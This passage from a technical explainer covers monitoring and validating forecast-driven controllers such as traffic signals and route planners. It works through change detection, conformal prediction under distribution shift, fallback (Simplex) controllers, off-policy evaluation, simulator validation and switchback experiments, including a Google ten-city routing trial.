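For a 5% false-alarm rate, the engineer raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20. Three large errors in the first five periods would be enough, since $4^3 \times (2/3)^2 \approx 28$. The engineer can check the stake after every period indefinitely, and the total chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%. This guarantee requires the chance of a large error to be at most 10% in every period, regardless of what happened earlier. Crashes cause runs of large errors, so a real test would need to allow for such runs.

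This simple bet has a serious weakness, because the stake dwindles during a long calm stretch and the gambler has to win it all back after a real change. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) divide the initial stake among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time, and each gambler holds its share in cash until it starts betting. The table applies both approaches to the example when large errors rise to 40% of periods after the change. The delays are approximate and assume that the gamblers already know the right size of bet.

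| Normal periods before the change | Delay with one gambler | Delay with staggered starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 100 | 82 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 737 | 45 |

The full method also learns how much to bet. It monitors a score computed from the inputs, such as a classifier's uncertainty, so it can't detect a change that doesn't affect the score. In a test on photographs, Liu and colleagues gave a classifier 8,000 clean images followed by corrupted ones. The median detection delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier betting method.

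They also prove that some growth in the delay is unavoidable if the chance of ever raising a false alarm must stay below a fixed limit. Classical detectors avoid this growth because they guarantee only a long average time between false alarms. Even with a guaranteed average of 10,000 decisions, a controller that decides every ten seconds could average one false alarm about every 28 hours.

Detecting a change is also different from detecting harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, raise an alarm only when

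$$\hat L_t > \hat U + \varepsilon$$

where $\hat L_t$ is a lower confidence bound on the loss in use, $\hat U$ an upper bound on the loss before deployment, and $\varepsilon$ the increase that the operator will tolerate. The lower bound stays valid under continuous checking. In a test on distorted images of handwritten digits, only moving the digit within the image consistently set off the alarm, although to a human eye this was arguably the mildest distortion.

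When conditions keep drifting, this test tracks the average loss since deployment, so a long period of low loss can hide a recent failure. Suppose the loss is 0.1 for 1,000 periods and then jumps to 0.4. With a tolerance of 0.05, the average crosses the limit only after 200 periods at the higher loss, even without statistical uncertainty. An engineer who uses this version should restart it regularly.

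### Conformal prediction, step by step

An alarm needs evidence from many forecasts, but a controller also needs to know how far wrong the next one might be. Conformal prediction, the method behind the ranges in Xuancheng, can supply this for any model. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Set aside some trips that played no part in fitting the model. Suppose there are nine.
2. Record the size of the forecast error on each and sort them. In minutes, they are 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.3, 3.0 and 5.2.
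3. Choose the coverage, $1-\alpha$, and compute $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. For 80% coverage, $k = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$.
4. Take the $k$-th smallest error, here 3.0 minutes.
5. Add and subtract it from each new forecast. A forecast of 12 minutes becomes a range of 9 to 15.

If the new trip is like the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the sorted list, so it falls in the first eight places 80% of the time. For 90% coverage, the range widens to 5.2 minutes either side. For 95% coverage, the range is infinite because $k$ is 10 and there are only nine errors.

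This argument holds only if the ten trips are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent trips under unchanged conditions are exchangeable. If roadworks double every error, a new trip's error stays within 3.0 minutes only if it would have been below 1.5 minutes without the roadworks, and coverage falls to roughly half.

### Weights for covariate shift

If only the mix of inputs has changed, weighting the old errors can restore coverage. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each past case the weight $w(x)$ that Shimodaira used for fitting models, the new density of its input divided by the old. For a new input $x$, the share of past case $i$ is

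$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

The new case also has a share, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. The half-width of the range is the smallest error at which the shares, added in order of increasing error, reach $1-\alpha$.

Suppose the three largest errors in the example came from heavy traffic, which used to make up a third of trips and now makes up two thirds. Heavy-traffic trips get a weight of 2 and the others 0.5. For a new trip in heavy traffic, the total weight, including the new trip's own, is 11. The errors up to 3.0 minutes account for 7 of the 11, or 64%, and including the error of 5.2 raises this to 82%. The 80% range therefore widens from 3.0 to 5.2 minutes either side.

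Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal ranges covered 90.2% of outcomes without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, though coverage varied more between trials because a few cases had much of the total weight. In the example, weighting reduces the effective sample size from nine trips to six, by the common formula $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$.

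The researchers knew the exact weights because they created that shift themselves, but an engineer working with real traffic has to estimate them. The method also assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed, so it can't correct for roadworks.

### The adaptive rule

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data change. Their method adjusts the miss rate used to compute the range after every outcome:

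$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate in use, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss (the outcome fell outside the range) and 0 for a hit. With a target of 10% and the paper's step size of 0.005, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so $\alpha_t$ has no net drift when the ranges contain 90% of outcomes.

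Over $T$ forecasts, the actual miss rate differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

With these settings the bound is $181/T$, or 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 forecasts. Making that many forecasts takes 28 hours for a controller that forecasts every ten seconds and 27 years for one that forecasts daily. A larger step tightens the bound but makes the ranges fluctuate more.

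In a test on share prices, ranges that did not adapt failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis, while the coverage of the adaptive ranges varied no more than chance would explain. But the guarantee applies to the long-run average, so coverage can still be poor in any particular hour. After a sudden change, moving from a 90% range to a 99% one takes 20 misses in a row. The guarantee also depends partly on the range becoming infinite whenever $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, and a controller can't plan with an infinite range. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a method that adjusts to the changing size of the shift and gives bounds on coverage over shorter periods.

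### When the controller causes the shift

A model that helps choose its own next inputs breaks exchangeability even if the outside world stays the same. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. Its main example is a model trained on measured proteins that proposes new ones. The model favours proteins for which it predicts high values, so past errors on ordinary proteins may understate the errors on the proposed ones. The remedy again uses weights, but each weight now depends on the training data, because different data would have led the model to propose different proteins. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to every kind of dependence, though the most general version is far too slow to compute.

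A range around the forecast still leaves open how far a new controller may depart from an old one. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a policy $\pi_0$ that the operator already considers safe, and limit the new policy $\pi$ to

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\left(\pi(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\right)$$

Suppose the old controller gave a side road an early green 10% of the time and the new one would do so 60% of the time. With $\beta = 3$, the new rate is capped at 30%. The other action stays at 40%, and after rescaling the two to sum to 100%, the side road gets an early green 43% of the time.

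The method chooses $\beta$ by reweighting the old policy's records to estimate how often each limited policy would break a safety rule. It adds an allowance for the next, unseen case and raises $\beta$ until the estimate reaches the operator's tolerance. In a test on synthetic sequence design, without a limit, more than 80% of proposals soon broke the rules. A moderate limit slightly improved the final designs because it wasted fewer trials. The guarantee holds on average over situations, and it assumes that the same action in the same situation has the same effect as before.

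That last assumption fails for pedestrians, because they react to a car's plan. The method in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) starts with a cautious plan and a wide range around the forecast, records how people behave, and then changes the plan in small steps. Before each step, it widens the measured range by the most that the new plan could alter people's paths. If pedestrians stayed within 1.2 metres of the forecast and the next plan could move them by another 0.3 metres, the car allows for 1.5 metres. This works only if a small change of plan causes a limited change in behaviour, which is doubtful when a pedestrian is deciding whether to cross at all. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) tests another iterative method in simulations with two or three interacting agents and reports success rates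 up to 9.6% higher than those of other conformal methods.

### Coverage where it matters

Good average coverage can hide poor coverage in heavy traffic, as in Xuancheng. If light traffic makes up 80% of periods and its ranges cover 98% of outcomes, overall coverage can be 90% even if those for heavy traffic cover only 58%. An engineer can calibrate rush hours separately because their times are known in advance. Each group then needs its own past errors, at least nine for a 90% range.

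Choosing between options raises a similar problem. If the upper limits for three routes each hold 90% of the time and fail independently, all three hold together only 73% of the time. A routing service could therefore calibrate the three limits jointly and might expect better routes.

### Better coverage and later arrivals in Beijing and Chengdu

*Joint Upper-Bound Coverage and Route-Choice Utility* (Long, Lei and colleagues, October 2026) tested that expectation with recorded road speeds from Beijing and Chengdu. In each city, the study replayed 14 days of traffic for 150 pairs of origins and destinations, with three possible routes each. This gave 117,600 route choices in Beijing and 52,500 in Chengdu for each setup.

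For every route, they combined the forecast speeds with past forecast errors to produce many possible travel times. The raw upper limit was the 90th percentile of those times. The calibrated limit was

$$U = q_{0.9} + \lambda s$$

where $q_{0.9}$ is the raw limit, $s$ the spread of the route's possible times, and $\lambda$ a single number fitted on separate days so that all three limits would hold together about 90% of the time. The service then chose the route with the lowest upper limit. A trip counted as late if it exceeded a fixed time budget. M1 and M2 are two of the forecasting models, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

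| | Beijing, M1 | Chengdu, M1 | Chengdu, M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint coverage, raw limits | 83.19% | 75.14% | 74.01% |
| Joint coverage, calibrated limits | 92.26% | 88.33% | 90.64% |
| Average gap between median and limit, minutes | 2.0 → 3.3 | 4.0 → 9.0 | 3.0 → 6.9 |
| Choices that changed | 2.89% | 19.10% | 16.62% |
| Change in late trips, percentage points | +0.16 (0.08 to 0.25) | +0.78 (0.59 to 0.97) | +0.92 (0.81 to 1.06) |
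| Change in mean travel time, seconds | +0.6 (0.4 to 0.8) | +3.1 (2.6 to 3.6) | +4.4 (4.1 to 4.7) |

Calibration improved joint coverage in all three setups, but trips became slightly slower and more often late. This happened because calibration widens the prediction intervals for uncertain routes more than for predictable ones, which can change how the routes rank.

| | Median time | Spread $s$ | Raw limit | Calibrated limit |
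|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 20 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| Route B | 22.5 | 1 | 24.5 | 25.5 |

The raw limits favour route A and the calibrated ones favour route B, although A is typically 2.5 minutes faster. If the raw percentiles are right and the budget is 24 minutes, A is late 10% of the time and B is late more often. Adding the same amount to both limits would still have favoured A. When Long and colleagues replaced $s$ with a constant in the Beijing setup, calibration changed no routes and had no effect on lateness.

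Most of the changes came where the two best routes had nearly equal raw limits. For Chengdu's M2, 60.3% of the changes fell in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap. Of the 8,728 changes, 756 made an on-time trip late and 273 made a late trip on time. The net result was 483 more late trips, which accounts for the 0.92-point rise in lateness.

Simpler rules did better with the same forecasts. In the M2 setup, 17.47% of trips were late with raw limits and 18.39% with calibrated ones, but only 16.81% were late when the service chose the route with the lowest average predicted time. Always choosing the route that was actually fastest would have left 12.83% late. In a supplementary Beijing analysis, the rule that minimised the estimated chance of lateness produced the fewest late trips. These results suggest choosing routes by the outcome that matters and using coverage to check the ranges.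 A driver who cares mainly about avoiding a rare, very long delay might still prefer route B.

In a separate comparison, M2 forecast Chengdu's speeds with 14.91% less error than the baseline model. With raw limits, it also reduced late trips by 1.46 percentage points and mean travel time by 7.5 seconds. Unlike in Xuancheng, the more accurate forecasts came with better decisions, but the two models had different patterns of error, so accuracy alone may not explain the gain.

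The speed data had already been smoothed and gap-filled, which may have hidden real variation. The replay also left out any effect of the chosen routes on traffic. The harm was small in absolute terms, at most 92 extra late trips in 10,000, but it is good evidence that better coverage doesn't guarantee better decisions.

### Planning for a range of outcomes

The service in that study used the upper limit as a score. A robust planner instead considers every outcome in a set $\mathcal{Y}$, such as a conformal range, and picks the action whose worst case is least bad. A distributionally robust planner does the same with a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability distributions close to the forecast:

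$$\text{robust: } \min_u \max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} C(u,y) \qquad\quad \text{distributionally robust: } \min_u \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[C(u,y)\right]$$

In the earlier example, the driver's main road takes 10 minutes on 80% of evenings and 13 on the other 20%, when it is busy, while the alternative always takes 12. The robust choice is the alternative, because its worst case is 12 minutes instead of 13. But the main road averages 10.6 minutes, so the robust choice adds an average of 1.4 minutes per trip. If busy evenings later rose to 90% of the total, the main road would average 12.7 minutes and the alternative would save an average of 0.7 minutes per trip.

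The distributionally robust planner's choice depends on how far the share of busy evenings might differ from 20%. If the share could be as high as 40%, the main road averages 11.2 minutes at worst, and the planner keeps using it. It switches only if the share could exceed two thirds. This approach usually suits repeated decisions, where losses average out, while the robust planner suits hazards that must not happen even once, such as a collision.

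Both versions protect only against what the set contains. Like the pessimistic penalties used in model-based planning, they also require someone to decide how much caution is enough. If a car must stay 1 metre from a pedestrian and the forecast may be off by up to 1.5 metres, the car needs 2.5 metres and can pass where the road leaves 3 metres. If the forecast may be off by up to 2.5 metres, the car needs 3.5 metres and has to wait.

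Preciado builds the set from all outcome probabilities consistent with the calibration tests the forecaster has passed. A change in the mix of situations can make those tests inadequate. In a synthetic study, covering a family of such changes required three more tests, and two well-chosen ones removed at least 80.8% of the worst-case bias in the plan's estimated value.

### When to hand over to a fallback controller

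If the forecast is too unreliable even for cautious planning, a simpler controller can take over. The standard design, called the Simplex architecture, combines a high-performance controller, a trusted fallback and a decision module that switches between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre of rolling and pulling up.

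Control has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. In the earlier example of a queue growing by two vehicles a minute, operators had to start the ten-minute diversion while the road had room for at least 20 more. If the alarm also takes ten minutes to detect the trouble, the road must have room for at least 40 more vehicles when the trouble begins.

When the fallback adds little delay, it is usually worth switching to it before anyone is nearly certain that the forecast is broken. If the fallback adds 5% to delays and a broken forecast adds 50%, switching is worthwhile whenever the chance of a broken forecast exceeds 10%. Suppose forecasts break on 1 day in 100, and the alarm sounds on 90% of those days and 5% of the others. The chance of a real failure after an alarm is then 15%, so switching is still worthwhile even though 85% of alarms are false. According to *Retrain,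 Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), researchers judge detectors by their detection delays and false alarms rather than by the usefulness of the response, but in this example the alarm is worth acting on only because the fallback adds so little delay.

The threshold can also be set from data. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a learned controller for a local power network, with a fallback optimiser that plans only one period ahead. The designers identify the critical states in a calibration set and choose the uncertainty threshold so that the fallback covers a target share of them.

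### Returning to the learned controller

According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the fallback in the traditional Simplex design keeps control forever once it takes over. That is safe, but one false alarm ends the benefit of the learned controller. The paper's version can switch back to the learned controller, and it retrains that controller after it proposes a dangerous action.

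Returning too early can lead to rapid switching, which can destabilise a system even when each controller is stable alone. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) therefore computes a minimum time to stay in each mode before the next switch. Using separate thresholds for handing over and returning also helps. For example, an operator might hand over when the average error exceeds ten cars and return only after it has stayed below six for an hour.

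The learned model can keep forecasting while the fallback controls traffic, so engineers can compare its forecasts with what happens. This shows whether the model can predict traffic under the fallback, but not whether plans based on its forecasts would work. A cautious return to the learned model would start at one junction, or in a quiet period, with the fallback ready to take over.

### A fallback that shares the failed sensor

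If a stuck detector reports an empty road, the learned controller keeps that road's light red while cars wait. Switching to MaxPressure, the rule that favours long queues, doesn't help because it relies on the same detector. A fixed timing plan is less efficient, but it needs no detector and eventually gives every road a green light.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) builds this requirement into the planner. The fallback may use only measurements that remain reliable when the learned vision system fails. The paper also rejects the assumption that a fallback is always safe. A delivery drone that loses its obstacle detector can land, but not if it is above trees or a road. The planner therefore keeps a route open to a recovery set, a group of states in which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the drone, this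 could mean resting on the ground in a field.

The designer must choose the largest vision error that the normal controller should tolerate. Raising this limit makes normal operation more cautious but triggers the fallback less often.

Sinha and colleagues used a photo-realistic simulator of an aircraft taxiing along a runway to show the need for a fallback. A neural network trained on clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position from camera images. In each of 20 runs, the network was accurate enough in clear weather, but its estimates deteriorated as soon as rain started after 20 seconds, and the aircraft left the runway. They report that their method kept the aircraft safe with few false alarms, and that calibrating the alarm for new conditions took orders of magnitude fewer examples than retraining the network.

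*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses GPS as the fallback sensor in a similar taxiing task. When a detector flags a camera image as unreliable, the controller takes the aircraft's position from GPS until a safe image arrives. In one version the aircraft also slows down and can stop completely if the unreliable images continue. The fallback appreciably reduced the set of starting positions that lead to failure. The extra checks lowered the control rate from 33 to 25 updates a second.

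Stopping is a good fallback for one aircraft on an empty runway, but it works less well when model confidence drops across a whole fleet at once, as happened to Waymo during the San Francisco blackout.

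## How to validate a forecast-driven controller

Alarms and fallbacks limit the damage once a controller is live. Before it goes live, engineers can find many of its faults with a series of tests, each more realistic than the last and usually slower and riskier.

| Test | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time-ordered backtest | How well the model forecasts later data from what was known at the time | Whether better forecasts improve any decision |
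| Decision backtest | Whether the decisions would have beaten a simple rule | The effect of each action on the next state |
| Oracle test | Whether the controller could use a perfect forecast | Whether a realistic forecast is good enough |
| Closed-loop simulation | Accumulated errors and unstable feedback | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Silent running beside the live controller | Late data, broken sensors, slow computation | The consequences of the new controller's actions |
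| Limited deployment | Real consequences in a few places or at quiet times | Effects that appear only at full scale |
| Full deployment | The effect on the whole system | Rare events, and slow changes in habits |

### Backtests in time order

Traffic at 8:05 is much like traffic at 8:00 and 8:10. If an engineer assigns records to training and test sets at random, the model can score well by interpolating between neighbouring records, which it can't do in real forecasting because the later records don't exist yet. A time-ordered backtest avoids this by training on earlier dates and testing on later ones. In Xuancheng, Long and colleagues used 13 days for training, the next 4 for choosing between models, 5 for sizing the prediction ranges and the last 7 for the final test. They also dropped 9 April because its file was identical to the one for 8 April. If one copy of a day is in the training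 set and the other is in the test set, the model is tested on data it was trained on.

To check for leakage, an engineer can pick a decision time, replace every later reading with random numbers and run the forecast again. If the forecast changes, it depends on information from the future. This check doesn't catch readings that were stamped before the decision time but arrived after it. A count stamped 8:05 may not reach the control room until 8:07, and someone may correct it the next day, so the log should also record when each value became available.

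Redesigning a controller after seeing its test results gradually fits it to the test data, which makes those data a weaker test. The final Xuancheng controller was the eighth version, and Long and colleagues had already run earlier versions on the same seven test days. This reuse would have favoured a positive result, so it is no reason to doubt the negative one they found. They nevertheless regard the seven days as used up, and say that any new controller should be specified in advance and tested on other data. They had also chosen queue length as the main measure beforehand, and they kept it when perfect information lengthened queues but reduced the time roads spent nearly full.

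### A baseline worth beating

A decision backtest runs the controller and a simple rule on the same recorded conditions and compares their losses. It works when the decision hardly affects the outcome being forecast, as when one driver among thousands picks a route.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a forecast-driven controller appears to succeed, in this test and in every later one. In the Xuancheng simulations, the planner with the forecast kept queues 16% shorter than fixed timing did, but 6% longer than MaxPressure did, which uses no forecast. The baseline also has to work properly. Long and colleagues couldn't trust the MaxPressure results from their first queue model, and those results might have made a forecast-driven controller look impressive by comparison. After they added minimum green times, the time lost in switching and finer time steps to the model, MaxPressure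 kept queues 20% shorter than fixed timing did.

The planner in Xuancheng failed the oracle test. If a controller passes it, an engineer can add gradually larger errors to the true future arrivals until the benefit disappears. For example, if the benefit is gone once arrivals are wrong by 10%, and the best available model is wrong by 20%, the project can stop. The added errors should resemble real ones, which tend to be largest in heavy traffic and to affect neighbouring roads together.

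### Estimating a new controller's value from old records

When actions affect the outcome, a replay is not enough, because the log contains only what followed the earlier controller's choices. If that controller sometimes varied its actions at random, an engineer can reweight the records. For example, if it gave a side road an early green in a random 10% of decisions and the new controller would always give one, the engineer keeps only the records with an early green and counts each one ten times.

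For a stretch of $H$ decisions, the weights multiply:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i \prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid x_{i,t})}{\pi_0(a_{i,t}\mid x_{i,t})}$$

Here $C_i$ is the total cost of stretch $i$, and $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the new and earlier controllers take the logged action $a$ in situation $x$. The estimate doesn't need a traffic model, and it is right on average if the probabilities are correct and the earlier controller had some chance of taking any action the new one might take in the same situation.

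This method needs a great many records. Five early greens in a row occur with probability $0.1^5$, or once in 100,000 stretches. A controller that decides every ten seconds takes 58 days to produce that many stretches. On average, those records would contain one example of the new controller running the junction for 50 seconds. There is a 37% chance that they contain no example, in which case the estimated cost is zero. If they contain two, the estimate is about twice what it should be. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ avoids these implausible values, but the estimate still depends on one or two stretches of traffic.

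Smaller changes are much easier to evaluate. The table shows the effective share of the log when the new controller gives an early green every time and when it does so only 20% of the time. Both values use the earlier formula for weighted conformal ranges.

| Decisions in a row | Early green every time | Early green 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 59% |
| 20 | Practically nothing | 12% |
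| 60 (ten minutes) | Practically nothing | 0.2% |

An engineer can stretch the data further by combining them with a model. For a single decision, the combined estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat C(x_i,\pi) + \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(C_i - \hat C(x_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

where $\hat C(x_i,\pi)$ is the model's predicted cost under the new controller and $\hat C(x_i,a_i)$ its prediction for the action in the log. The model supplies an estimate for every record, and the reweighted records correct its average error. If it predicts 28 car-minutes of delay after an early green but the matching records average 31, the correction is about 3. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust, because it is right on average if either the probabilities or the model is correct.

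Neither version works without overlap between the logged actions and those the new controller would choose. MaxPressure logs have little overlap because MaxPressure normally makes the same choice whenever the queues are the same. If human operators acted on something they didn't log, the action probabilities will also be wrong. The estimate is also open to the Lucas critique, because behavior recorded under the old controller may change under the new one.

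### Closed-loop simulation

A simulator can supply the actions missing from the log and run a controller for simulated weeks. As the driving benchmarks showed, testing in simulation can reverse a ranking based on open-loop scores. Engineers can also safely jam a detector, close a bridge, turn off half the signals or let simulated drivers respond to the app, and check whether the fallback takes over in time.

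The results are only as reliable as the simulator. The simulator used for Xuancheng models queues in aggregate and leaves out lane changes, car-following, and background traffic from outside the network. Long and colleagues therefore say their findings are not evidence of performance in the field.

### Validating the simulator

The usual check is to compare simulated traffic with real traffic. In one such exercise, Google calibrated a simulator with car counts from 415 road segments. The remaining root-mean-square error was 22% of the average count off-peak and 35% at peak. By the same measure, simulated trip times differed from those in Google Maps navigation logs by 17% off-peak and 25% at peak. The fit was worst in heavy traffic, when a controller has the most to do.

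Errors of this size are larger than many of the effects engineers use simulators to measure. Arora and colleagues, for instance, estimated a 6.5% saving in travel time in their simulation of Salt Lake City. A percentage saving like this will still be correct if the simulator makes every trip 25% too long, but it will be too large if the simulator understates congestion on the side streets that absorb diverted cars.

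Models that match the counts can also disagree about where the cars are going. Suppose 1,000 cars an hour cross a bridge. They might all be heading for the city centre, or all be passing through to a motorway. A model of either pattern would reproduce the count, but the two models would predict different effects from retiming the signals in the centre. Boettiger's fishery models had the same problem.

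A better test is therefore whether the simulator can reproduce the effect of a past change. Most cities have retimed signals or closed a road at some point. An engineer can calibrate the simulator on data from before the change, simulate the change, and compare the predicted difference with the recorded one. A simulator that predicts the effect of a bridge closure deserves more trust than one that only matches traffic on an ordinary day. However, few cities have many such events, and each one tests only the kind of change it involved.

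Tuning and testing a controller on the same simulator can also make it look better than it is. Suppose an engineer tries 100 settings that would all perform equally well on the street, and the simulator's estimate of delay under each one has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2%. The winning setting will look about 5% better than the average, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. The gain will persist when the engineer reruns that setting with fresh random traffic, because the simulator makes the same error every time. A second simulator with independent errors would show no gain on average. In practice, simulators share many assumptions, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

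### Silent running

In silent running, the new controller receives live data and records what it would do, while the existing controller operates the lights. Engineers may find that the planner takes 12 seconds to make a decision that is due every 10 seconds, or that one detector reports two minutes late. They can also set the thresholds for live alarms before anything depends on them.

This test is still open-loop, so after the two controllers disagree, the new one makes its next decision from a queue that its own choice might have prevented. Engineers can check the forecast when the controllers agree, but in those cases the new controller makes no difference.

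Counting how often the controllers disagree is still useful. If they differ in only 1% of decisions, even a large improvement in those decisions will be hard to detect in a trial. Engineers can also check the largest disagreements for obviously wrong plans.

### Why randomising trips misleads

The new controller can then take over on a small scale. Measuring its benefit with a randomized comparison, as in a drug trial, may be misleading. An app could, for example, give new route advice to a random half of its trips and compare their travel times with the rest.

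A trial that gives new advice on only some trips can miss its benefit because the trips share roads. Suppose 1,000 cars take a main road where a trip lasts $10 + n/100$ minutes and $n$ is the number of cars. Each trip then takes 20 minutes. The new advice diverts 40% of the trips that receive it to a side road that always takes 18 minutes. In a trial on half the trips, 200 cars leave the main road, and trips on both roads take 18 minutes. Travel times are therefore identical with and without the advice, so it seems useless. If every trip received it, 400 cars would leave, the main road would take 16 minutes, and the average would fall to 16.8 minutes.

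The error can also be in the opposite direction. In the earlier example of two equal roads, 60% of commuters use road A and 40% use road B, which is faster. An app tells a random 10% of commuters to take B. They arrive 3.8 minutes sooner on average than the others, but if every commuter followed the same advice, they would jam road B.

| Advice | Apparent effect in the trial | Effect of giving it to everyone |
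|---|---|---|
| Divert 40% of trips to the side road | None | 3.2 minutes faster |
| Take yesterday's faster road | 3.8 minutes faster | 38.4 minutes slower |

Statisticians call this interference: one trip's treatment changes another trip's outcome. More trips don't help, since the trial measures the wrong difference, however precisely.

### Switchback experiments and carry-over

A switchback experiment avoids the problem by switching the whole system between the old and new controllers from one period to the next. On a day with the new controller, every driver experiences the traffic it produces. The estimated effect is the average outcome under the new controller minus the average under the old one.

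Effects from one period can still carry over into the next and distort its measurements. Suppose a queue would average 40 cars under the old controller and 30 under the new one, a true difference of 10 cars. After each switch, the queue closes half of the remaining gap to its new average every hour. The table shows the difference we would measure from hourly counts if the controllers strictly alternated.

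| Length of each period | Periods in four weeks | Difference using every count | Difference without the early counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 672 | 3.3 | – |
| 4 hours | 168 | 5.6 | 8.2 (first 2 hours dropped) |
| 12 hours | 56 | 8.3 | 9.8 (first 4 hours dropped) |

Longer periods reduce the bias but leave fewer periods to compare. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) analyses this trade-off for systems where, as in the queue, the influence of the past fades at a steady rate. The error of a standard switchback shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, where $T$ is the length of the experiment, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ if no effects carried over between periods. Halving the error then takes an experiment eight times as long, rather than four. Dropping the data from a well-chosen stretch at the start of each period, known as a burn-in, almost restores the faster rate.

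Choosing the burn-in requires some idea of how long the effects last. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes estimating this with a series of specially designed switchbacks, and shows how often to switch to limit the worst-case error.

Engineers can easily overestimate how much data they have. A city that logs its average speed every minute for four weeks has 40,320 readings, but if it switches controllers daily, it has only 28 assignments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) gives a significance test that accounts for this. The test compares the result with those expected if different blocks of time had received the new controller and the controller had no effect, using only outcomes that carry-over could not have affected. It is valid if the engineer has set the length of the carry-over correctly. The paper also includes tests for carry-over and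 for anticipation, in which people change their behaviour before a switch because they know it is coming.

*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) warns against switchback experiments when carry-over is strong, switching is expensive, conditions change rapidly, or users and regions interact in complex ways. For example, changing controllers costs more at a power station that takes hours to start than at traffic signals, which can switch plans overnight at little cost.

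### Google's ten-city trial

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes the most substantial field test of this kind in road traffic, a six-month switchback experiment that Google ran in ten large US cities and announced in July 2026. The researchers picked about 100 road segments with recurring congestion in each city. On treatment days, Google Maps added a penalty to those segments when choosing routes, so it sent trips around them if another route took about as long. On control days, it used its ordinary algorithm. The change applied to the whole city at once and altered under 2% of the observed trips.

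| Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Speed on the targeted segments | About 2% faster |
| Fuel consumption rate on the targeted segments | 0.5–1.0% lower |
| Speed on all affected segments | About 0.35% faster |
| Speed on all affected segments at morning and afternoon peaks | About 0.5% faster |

The affected segments include the roads that received the diverted cars, so the gain did not come merely from moving congestion from one street to another. In Atlanta, traffic moved from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the city, and each took only a little more traffic. Because the researchers measured road speeds, the result includes drivers who don't use Google Maps.

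These effects are small, with a speed gain of 0.35% shortening a 20-minute drive by about four seconds. Google needed ten cities to detect a gain of that size. If a city's average speed varied by 3% from day to day (an invented figure), comparing 91 treatment days with 91 control days would give a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, which is larger than the effect. Using ten cities that vary independently would reduce the standard error to 0.14 points. The researchers fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model, which makes a separate estimate for each city and hour but also draws on data from the others.

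Most queues clear overnight, so carry-over from congestion seems modest here, but drivers' habits last longer. A driver whom the app diverted on Monday may choose the same route unprompted on Tuesday, when the ordinary algorithm is running. Control days would then partly resemble treatment days, and the trial would understate the benefit. Alternating days also can't measure how people would respond to permanent use, because drivers have little time to adapt before the routing changes back. Under permanent use, drivers might notice that a usual bottleneck is moving faster and return to it, filling the space that the diverted cars had left, and some people might make trips they would otherwise have skipped.

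The trial also provides little evidence about the effects of a larger intervention. Diverting 2% of trips to routes of similar length used spare capacity on other roads, and diverting 20% might exhaust it. Google chose the cities partly for their congestion and data quality, so a smaller or less congested city may gain less. The trial compared two routing rules, one of which avoided segments chosen from historical patterns, but it didn't test whether a more accurate live forecast would improve either rule.

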